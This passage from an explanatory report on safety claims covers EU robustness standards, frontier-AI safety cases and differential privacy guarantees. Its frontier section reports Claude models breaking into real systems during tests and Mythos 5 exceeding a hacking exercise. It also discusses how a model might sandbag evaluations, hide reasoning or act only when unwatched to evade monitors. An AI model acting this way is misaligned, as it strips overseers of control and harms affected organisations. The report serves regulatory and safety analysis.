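A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 gives providers who follow the standard a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that their systems meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why the system falls short.

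Providers don't have to follow the standard, but if they don't, they must describe and defend their own solution. The bank, for example, might have to explain why 76% in a bad year is "appropriate". The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. It determines who must prove what, and is not evidence that the network will work in a recession.

Standards matter particularly for credit scoring because the Act lets providers of these systems assess their own compliance. The standard may therefore be the only outside influence on the robustness test until an authority investigates. Bank supervisors, by contrast, expect effective challenge from people who can get a model changed.

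No harmonised standard on robustness exists yet. The Commission's original deadline was April 2025, and that October the standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC (2025), announced an exceptional, temporary measure to speed up the work. Their committee first covered accuracy and robustness in one draft. The German standards body DIN lists a separate robustness project, planned as EN 18229-5, that began on 4 August 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*), 16 months before the credit-scoring duties start. European standards take six years on average (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026), though the committee can reuse its earlier draft.

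A finished standard doesn't give a presumption of conformity until it is harmonised under the Act. The quality management standard, EN 18286, passed its final vote in June 2026, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as not harmonised. If the robustness standard is late, the Commission can issue "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In October 2026 it proposed clearer rules for using them as a back-up.

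The public has little access to this process. Copyright restricts who can read the finished standards, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how they are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable, because the standards may in practice decide what "appropriate" means for people who apply for a loan.

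### What ISO/IEC 24029 requires

An international series, ISO/IEC 24029, already deals with the robustness of neural networks. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, describe its contents. Part 1 is a technical report, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do, but its methods are more realistic. An assessor has to choose a performance measure that suits the task and can then use three types of method:

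- Statistical methods measure how far performance drops from its level on unaltered data. The bank's network drops from 80% to 76% in a year with many defaults, and the assessor decides whether four points is acceptable.
- Formal methods prove a property for every input in a stated region. The bank might prove that no decision changes if an applicant's income is wrong by up to 2% and everything else is correct.
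- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Experienced loan officers might review the network's decisions on unusual applications.

The proof about income covers typing errors and small exaggerations but not a recession, while the statistical test covers a bad year but gives no assurance about an individual applicant.

Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. Part 3, still in preparation in late 2025, should cover adversarial attacks and distribution shift, so it is the most relevant part for a lender. An assessor who follows the series still has to decide which disturbances to test and how large a drop in performance to allow.

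### Is "robustness" too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that "robustness" means little until somebody specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. They compare two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer network against six types of deliberate attack. They trained the tuberculosis network on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both tests were about robustness, but passing one would be almost no evidence that a network could pass the other.

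They conclude that standards for all sectors need a second layer for each domain that lists the relevant disturbances and gives guidance on tests and thresholds. Because standards age quickly, they also propose a shared collection of good practice that providers can add to. The Commission's request for standards allows for such detail where relevant, but the standards work has mostly stayed general so far. DIN describes the earlier draft on accuracy and robustness as high-level requirements for all sectors, plus a method for adapting them to particular domains.

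The usual reply, that one law covering credit, medicine and recruitment cannot set numerical limits, is right. Suppose the Act allowed accuracy to fall by at most two percentage points. If 2% of borrowers default, a useless model that predicts repayment for everyone is 98% accurate. If defaults double to 4%, its accuracy falls to 96%, and the model still complies. For a cancer detector, the same two-point fall could consist entirely of missed tumours.

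But this is an argument only against fixing numbers in the Act. A law can still require every provider to name the disturbances it tested, their size and the drop in performance it considers acceptable, and leave the values to each sector. Article 13 already comes close to requiring this, and a standard or a Commission guideline could add what is missing without new legislation.

### Beginning an audit with a claim

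In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn Article 15 into a list of checks. The list includes stress tests, drift detection, deliberate attacks by testers, backup components and a way to hand control to a person. It helps an auditor who would otherwise forget a check. But many of the checks establish only that an activity took place. A bank could pass the drift detection check by showing that it monitors its applicants, even if it has never decided how much drift would make the network unsafe to use.

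Owotogbe and colleagues recommend starting from a clearly defined claim instead of an available test. A team that starts with its software toolkit will probably add random noise to applicants' data, because the toolkit makes that easy. If the claim is that the network works for salaried borrowers at default rates of up to 5%, random noise doesn't test it, and the auditor needs data from years with high default rates.

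This study, published in October 2026, searched the literature, kept 74 of 2,890 records and derived 43 requirements for what a robustness audit should cover. In a survey, 128 practitioners then rated these requirements, and 81% of their ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Comments from two respondents led to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers, which nobody has rated because it was not in the survey.

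Several of the requirements would improve audits under the Act. Auditors should list what they left out, explain how restricted access limits their conclusions and disclose who chose and paid them. They should also reassess a system when its data, users or surroundings change, which would cover the bank whose customers change while its model stays the same. For standards bodies, the study recommends common rules for supporting a claim, with thresholds that can vary by sector if auditors justify them.

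The high level of agreement is weak evidence that the requirements work. Nobody has yet tried them in a real audit or checked whether two auditors who use them reach similar conclusions. Of the respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. People also tend to agree when a survey asks whether audits should be thorough. Support for independent review was among the lowest, at 76%, though most other respondents were neutral. Regulators should still treat independence as essential, given the record of banks that checked their own models.

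### Thresholds that providers declare

If the law leaves the number open, somebody has to choose it. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose that the provider declare a threshold and record the reasons for it, so that an assessor can dispute them. Their formula is

threshold = max(floor, claimed performance − tolerated loss).

The claimed performance comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the minimum comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Software then tests the system before each release and blocks the release if the result is below the threshold.

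They tried this on a chatbot that gives financial advice and counts as high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness. In a test with 200 attacks, 8% got the chatbot to give prohibited advice, so it resisted 92%. Suppose the tolerated loss is two points and the floor is 90%. If the provider had claimed 97%, the threshold would be 95%, and the chatbot would fail. If the provider had claimed 91%, the threshold would be the 90% floor, and the chatbot would pass.

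A provider that claims less therefore faces an easier test, though never one below the floor. This is fair if customers see the claim and can choose a better product, but borrowers rarely choose their bank's software. The floor has to protect them, so the provider shouldn't set it. The test also needs a margin for chance. With 200 attacks, a result of 92% is uncertain by about four points either way, which is too imprecise to distinguish a true rate of 90% from one of 95%.

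The list of attacks matters as much as the threshold, because a provider can raise its score by choosing attacks that are easier to withstand. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the result depends on the quality of the attacks. Declaring a threshold without the list has the same flaw as guaranteeing a cap without stating the uncertainty set, because the reader can't tell in either case what conditions the claim covers.

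Their proposal is more convincing on when to repeat a test. The chatbot drew its answers from a collection of documents that staff rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, the share of questions on which it made things up rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the underlying model stayed the same. Under the Act, only a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, and it is doubtful that new documents count. The proposed software detects such a rebuild and calls for a new test. It found all eight problems that a manual audit had found in the chatbot, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. But Paul and Nandy tested only two systems, using checks they had designed themselves.

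Domain standards and declared thresholds would work best together. For credit scoring, financial supervisors could prescribe the conditions, such as default rates of 5% and 8%, and set a floor for each. The bank would then declare its own threshold for each condition, at or above the floor, give its reasons and publish the result in the instructions.

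## Safety claims about frontier AI models

A supervisor can prescribe test conditions for a credit model because the model does one job. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, does thousands, and its developer can't predict everything people will ask of it. The developer also can't define a safe zone as every request within a fixed mathematical distance of a safe one, because text doesn't fit that kind of measure and a dozen harmless requests can add up to a harmful project.

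Developers therefore list the threats that worry them most, such as a terrorist who gets help with a weapon or a model that sabotages its developer's research, and argue that each is unlikely. The uncertainty set consists of this list and the developer's beliefs about what the model can do. A safety case sets out the whole argument for a given use, with its evidence and assumptions.

For any one threat, a developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to carry it out, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Inability is usually the easiest to test, but the argument no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. Safeguards may work only until an attacker finds a way around them. What a model would try to do is the hardest to establish, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

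Reviewers challenge a safety case by looking for threats it omits, or for evidence that would look the same if the claim were false. For example, a monitoring log with no alarms could mean that the model behaved well or that the monitor doesn't work. Reviewers also look for an assumption that supports several steps of the argument, because all of those steps fail if the assumption is false.

### What an evaluation assumes

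Much of the evidence in these arguments comes from tests of dangerous abilities. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines the reasoning behind such tests. Evaluators pick a threat, design a proxy task that needs similar skills, and try to get the model to do it. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds protection. If it fails, the developer concludes that the model is probably safe to release.

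That conclusion rests on three assumptions:

- The evaluators have thought of every relevant threat.
- A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one. An unexpected route to the same harm would break this link.
- The evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can. It might fail because they gave it poor tools, or because it deliberately underperformed.

Suppose each assumption has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The test then catches a dangerous model about 73% of the time (0.9³). If the evaluators thought beforehand that the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and safe models always fail the task, a failure lowers that chance to

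(0.1 × 0.27) / (0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9) ≈ 3%.

This reduction is worthwhile but far from proof. Barnett and Thiergart likewise think developers should run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions behind them, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators then only have to find what a malicious person could find, and they can give themselves an advantage, for instance by testing a version of the model without safety training. For a model that acts on its own, evaluators have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and the model may find ways to cause harm that no human would. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions in that case.

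Claims about future models need seven more assumptions. Developers watch for warning abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, so the gap between the two must be wide enough for a test to fall inside it. If the dangerous ability appears at twice the training compute of the warning ability, and the developer tests each time compute has grown fourfold, there is only a 50% chance that a test falls in the gap, because the gap is one doubling wide and the tests are two doublings apart. Nobody knows how to predict the size of the gap, or whether there will be one.

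Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, except where publication would be dangerous, and that outside experts review the justifications. Under their proposal, development should stop if the experts find the justifications inadequate.

Taken literally, this rule would halt most frontier development, because Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently justify the assumptions about autonomous AI. They accept that consequence, and want development of high-risk systems to continue only if the assumptions hold with very high probability. In practice, though, a developer who admits a weak assumption loses permission to continue, while one who glosses over it may not.

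Bank supervisors took a less drastic approach to assets whose prices nobody could model well. They let banks keep the assets but made them hold extra capital. An AI regulator could attach a restriction to each unjustified assumption, such as a limit on who may use the model. Limiting users would work better against misuse than against autonomous sabotage, which could begin inside the developer before any release. Only limits on training or internal use would help against that threat. A duty to declare assumptions is worth having even without a halt.

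### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed arguments of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the situation as of 15 July. By then, the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

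The rating applies mainly to Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Misalignment here means, roughly, that something in a model's processing could influence its output in a way that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, plant flaws in code or training data for later models, escape the company's control, or interfere with other AI developers or governments.

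The argument starts from a formula:

expected harm = P(misalignment) × harm if it occurs × share of harm that safeguards don't prevent.

Anthropic applies the formula to known misalignment, to unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and to unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the formula is true by definition. The argument depends on eight claims about the sizes of its terms, which Anthropic expresses mostly in words such as "unlikely".

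The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. In tests, they were poor at hiding their reasoning and disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Without it, a failure to find serious misalignment would prove little, because the models might have concealed it.

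In its case for safeguards, Anthropic argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause serious harm, so monitoring would catch at least one. If monitoring catches 20% of attempts, the chance that 20 independent attempts all escape detection is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But a model that could tell when nobody was watching would act only then. Its attempts would not be independent, and all 20 might escape detection.

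Ord and colleagues proposed a correction for arguments that may be flawed, and it applies here. If there is a 5% chance that the first claim is false, and a one-in-100 risk of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is at least one in 2,000, however safe the models are if the claim is true. Anthropic allowed for this kind of doubt by rating the risk for the listed pathways "low" because it had become less certain, although its claims alone implied "very low".

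Barnett and Thiergart's three assumptions all appear in the argument.

| Assumption | Where Anthropic relies on it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list of threats | The claim that its threat modelling is sufficient | The threat model leaves out honest mistakes and careless code |
| Valid proxy tasks | Its use of alignment tests to predict behaviour in real work | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
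| Adequate elicitation | The claim about covert capabilities | A model that is good at hiding abilities may hide this one |

Anthropic lists the second and third doubts among its own limitations, which is good practice. Mowshowitz emphasizes the first. Anthropic wrote the list of eight pathways and then explained how it had dealt with each, so success on those eight is weak evidence about a ninth. Similarly, a classifier's success on the images it was trained on is weak evidence about how it will perform on new ones. A regulator could ask somebody else to add pathways after the developer has finished its defences, and then test how well the defences work against them.

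### Incidents that monitoring missed

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the claim that Anthropic would notice trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems on three occasions during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The scan missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic discovered after it began assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator in August.

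Mowshowitz asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice sabotage when it missed these break-ins until it went back to look for them. The criticism is fair, although monitoring of past tests may be weaker than monitoring of the internal work where sabotage would matter most. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using an automated filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious. Using Claude makes a search of this size feasible, but a reviewer that shares the blind spots of the model it checks offers less protection than an independent one.

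In a separate case, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 itself a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. This 21% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because the test conditions were so unusual. But the institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it issued its risk report ten days later. The report's "low" rating was therefore made without a detailed study of the most relevant new evidence about one of the models it covered.

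### What METR concluded

METR is a non-profit organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models. In October 2026 three of its staff published a review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July was low.

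They based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The second criticism is more damaging for a regulator, because if a method would probably produce a rating of "low" even when the risk was higher, that rating is weak evidence, much like a green result from a backtest that inaccurate models often pass.

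An argument from inability works whatever the model is inclined to do. A model that can't carry out a long secret plan doesn't pose that threat, even if its training went badly wrong. But developers are working hard to remove the inability. By June, METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. Using other evidence as well, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Skill at software is different from skill at sabotage, but the June result suggests that inability is becoming harder to demonstrate by testing.

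The margin also looks thin for a related threat. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of a weak monitor could help someone evade it. Regulators could still require reviewers to state whether withheld material makes a claim stronger or weaker, which reviewers can usually do without revealing the material.

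### Whether the review was effective challenge

Bank supervisors judge a challenger by incentives, competence and influence. METR had better incentives than Anthropic's own staff because it doesn't sell the models. But Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers state that they didn't change any conclusion during Anthropic's review of the text. The veto is still a problem, because a reviewer who expects to need permission may write more cautiously from the start.

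Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify some METR staff from auditing Anthropic. These ties don't show that any finding was wrong, and METR has published unwelcome findings. But a bank would have trouble defending its use of a validator with the same connections.

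The reviewers were competent, but they worked only from the internal risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They were like validators who can read a model's documentation but can't run the model. METR had more access the year before, when its staff received unredacted drafts and interviewed employees for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). One of their questions helped Anthropic discover an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

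METR has limited influence. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Under the 2011 bank guidance, a record of such changes would count in a validator's favour. But this change was only to a document, and a bank's validator should also be able to restrict a model's use. The October review could not do that because it appeared three months after the date it assessed, when Anthropic had already released another model.

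Anthropic has since changed the terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the idea to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

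METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the first results of giving evaluators greater access. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than silent omission, but outsiders still have to take METR's word that the evidence supports its conclusions.

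Better access largely makes up for evaluators' weakness in competence, but it does much less for their influence because, as Gyges points out, Anthropic can withdraw that access. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to stop an activity. Amodei's comparison with banking would be much closer if a law gave evaluators a right of entry and gave someone the power to act on their findings.

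### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to replace arguments of this kind with mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an advanced system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

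A warehouse robot is a simple example. In the world model, the robot moves at 2 metres per second and, when it brakes, slows by 2 metres per second every second. People walk at up to 2 metres per second. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches anyone. The robot needs one second and one metre to stop, and a person can cover two metres in that second. The verifier can therefore prove that the robot meets this specification if it brakes whenever somebody comes within three metres.

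The proof is correct, but it covers only the warehouse in the world model. Someone running at five metres per second covers five metres while the robot stops, so the robot would have to start braking at six metres. It would also have to start braking at six metres if a wet floor halved its braking power, even if everyone was walking. The world model therefore determines the uncertainty set, and the verifier can't detect that the world model has left out runners or puddles.

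Dalrymple and colleagues make a strong case that testing alone is inadequate. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its protections within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues slightly overstate what testing can show in one of their examples. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about three per million miles. Even this inference could fail, as they note, if other drivers began to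 behave more aggressively around such cars.

The most serious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that its world model may be inadequate. Physics describes a braking robot well, but no comparable theory predicts what happens after a chatbot gives a million people advice about their health or their employers. Someone also has to define "harm" precisely enough for a proof. If the world model is faulty, a capable system that uses it to search for the best plan will tend to find plans that score well because of the faults, much as a bank's choice of loans amplifies the errors in its model.

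Dalrymple and colleagues propose handling uncertainty by making the world model deliberately cautious, or by using several world models and specifications at once. But if the robot has to allow for a sprinter at 10 metres per second, it must brake whenever anyone is within 11 metres, and it would hardly move in a busy warehouse. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that any empirical test relies on fairly strong assumptions, for example that the test cases resemble real use. This is a good reason to prefer a method that makes people write their assumptions down, although the written assumptions may still be false.

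Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the necessary tools. Some working systems outside the programme have the same three-part structure on a small scale. For lean-zip, a compression program that AI wrote and proved correct, the specification is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, and the verifier is Lean. Its world model includes the assumption that Lean's supporting code works, but testers found one of their two bugs in that code. The CAGE method for AI agents checks a proposed action against a written policy, and its world model is a short list of errors that a tool's record might contain.

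Both systems operate in small, closed environments. They also suggest that progress will be uneven. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, which helps with the verifier, but a better prover can't determine how fast people run in a particular warehouse. For now, the approach is much better suited to a narrow component, such as the check between an AI agent and a payment system, than to a whole general-purpose model.

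### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries matter because threats like sabotage could arise before a model is released.

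The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. This definition may not cover a model that gradually corrupts safety research over several years, because there might never be a single incident.

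SB 53 doesn't expressly require developers to state the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer could report that a model failed its tests for dangerous abilities without saying how hard the evaluators had tried to make it succeed. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a statement that hid a known weakness might be illegal. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

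New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises the state's banks and insurers, so its staff should be familiar with models that work only under certain conditions.

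Laws that hold developers to their own published frameworks give them a reason to promise little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that Anthropic created a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz considers the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

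The European Union comes closest to asking for the uncertainty set. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and document their tests. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter must explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. But only the AI Office receives the full explanation, and developers must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A hospital that builds a service on the model may therefore never learn under what conditions the explanation would fail.

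## Differential privacy: official advice on reading a mathematical guarantee

A hospital that did receive the conditions behind a guarantee would still have to judge them. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published advice on doing this for differential privacy, a proven limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Differential privacy doesn't make a system accurate or hard to fool. It is a useful example here because of this advice and because researchers have tested what ordinary people take the guarantee to mean.

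### What ε promises

*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that asks a manager's staff whether they feel supported and tells the manager how many answered "no". The manager knows that everyone except one employee will answer "yes". An exact count of 1 would reveal that this employee answered "no", so the company adds random noise to the count and reports, say, 0.7 or −1.2.

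The procedure is differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible reports,

P(report in S | D₁) ≤ e^ε × P(report in S | D₂).

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any report can become when one person takes part or changes their answer. By Bayes' rule, the manager's odds that the employee answered "no" can therefore rise by a factor of at most e^ε after reading the report. If the manager put the chance at 50% before reading it, the chance can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

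| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities, e^ε | Manager's belief, starting from 50% | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | At most 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | At most 73.1% | 1 |
| 10 | 22,026 | At most 99.995% | 0.1 |

The last column applies to a common method that adds Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε. When ε is 10, a manager who rounds the report to the nearest whole number gets the true count more than 99% of the time. When ε is 0.1, the employee is well protected, but the noise averages 10, so the report is nearly useless for a team of eight.

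The limit holds for every such pair of datasets, whatever else the manager knows. No change in the data can invalidate it, whereas a recession can take a credit model outside its uncertainty set. The conditions that can fail are about the system around the data, such as who can see the raw answers and how many reports the company issues.

Differential privacy, even when perfectly implemented, limits only the effects of including a person's own data, so published statistics can still lead to harm. If they show that self-employed borrowers default more often, for example, a lender may reject a self-employed applicant whose data were not included.

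### What a full claim has to state

NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* to help organisations assess such claims. They picture a guarantee as a pyramid with ε at the top, in which each layer depends on the ones below. Near and Darais (2023) had already explained the layers in a draft, and NIST says the later changes made the language more precise.

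According to the draft, an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many real systems use values of up to 20, which may not protect people well. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that the US Census Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 census data used to redraw voting districts. That allows a ratio of about 330 million, so the theorem alone guarantees each person very little. The true leak may be far smaller, because the total covers many statistics and describes the worst case. Evidence for that has to come from other sources, such as attempts to identify people in the published data.

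The claim must also state the unit of privacy, which specifies whose data, or how much of it, may differ between the two datasets. Suppose a taxi firm promises an ε of 0.1 for each trip. Each trip that differs between the datasets can multiply the probability by e^0.1, so for a passenger with 100 trips the limit is e^10, or 22,026, the same as with an ε of 10. Near and Darais warn that protecting single trips may not hide where a passenger lives or works. They recommend treating all of one person's data as the unit unless there is a good reason not to, and consider the choice of unit in many ways more important than ε.

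Differential privacy guarantees also rest on assumptions about whom people trust with their data. In the central model, an organisation collects exact data and adds noise to the results it publishes, so people have to trust it with the originals. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the organisation never receives exact data, but the statistics are less accurate. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without naming the model hasn't said who can see the raw data.

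Many systems use a looser definition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. A δ of 0.00001 would permit a procedure that gives each person's full record a one-in-100,000 chance of being published, which would expose about ten people on average in a database of a million. Near and Darais advise against building systems on this definition where possible, because other variants are as useful and rule out this kind of exposure.

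Those variants have their own parameters, which companies convert to ε and δ for comparison. In one of the draft's examples, the same guarantee converts to either ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01 or ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A vendor could advertise the lower ε without improving anyone's privacy. Near and Darais therefore want vendors to publish the original parameters too, so that others can repeat the conversion.

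### How a correct theorem can accompany a leak

The theorem covers only what the company releases through the noisy procedure. If hackers steal the raw answers, the manager's report may still satisfy the inequality exactly, but the employee has no privacy left. The same happens if the company also publishes exact figures from the same data. Near and Darais list both among the hazards, along with faulty software. They recommend well-tested libraries over custom code, which may contain rounding errors like those that make some robustness certificates false.

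Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. The ε values of separate analyses add up, so ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each can total up to 1. A system that answers analysts' questions needs a limit on this total, called a privacy budget, and must refuse new questions once the total reaches it. A firm might raise the limit instead, as JPMorgan did when its traders breached their risk limits. An auditor should check the log of past analyses as well as the stated budget.

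One hazard is that the added noise distorts statistics about small minorities most. Noise with an average size of 10 hardly affects a count of 10,000 but overwhelms a count of 8. Text poses a different problem. An email may describe someone other than its author, which makes it unclear whose data it is and therefore what one unit should be. This is a serious obstacle to promising differential privacy for a language model.

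### A budget that renewed every day

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use local differential privacy to protect some of its users' data even from Apple itself. It didn't disclose its values of ε, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out from the software and its configuration files. Each item a Mac sent had an ε of 1 or 2, in line with values researchers commonly use.

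But a Mac could send several items a day. The settings allowed two new words with an ε of 2 each, plus one emoji, ten links into apps and one search hint with an ε of 1 each. These add up to 16, or a ratio of about 8.9 million. The allowance renewed every day, so the total could reach 480 over 30 days, with no upper limit over the life of the device.

A simpler system than Apple's shows why the renewal matters. A device that answers a yes-or-no question with an ε of 1 can give the true answer 73% of the time and the false one otherwise, so nobody can be sure of the truth from one report. If the device answers the same question with fresh noise every day for 30 days, the more common answer is the true one more than 99% of the time. Near and Darais write that a daily limit protects what somebody does on one day but not what they do every day.

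Apple had said that the reports carried no identifiers and that it periodically deleted them from its servers. If so, it would be hard to link one person's 30 reports. But users would then have to trust Apple, and the local model was supposed to remove that need. Tang and colleagues praised Apple for using the technique and asked it to publish its settings and limit the total privacy loss. Their findings cover one version of the software, not Apple's current products.

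People can misread failure rates for AI systems in the same way. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of 10,000 answers, and the errors are independent, a person who asks it 20 questions a day has about a 52% chance of receiving such advice within a year. A regulator should ask for the chance of failure over a realistic period of use.

### What people think the guarantee covers

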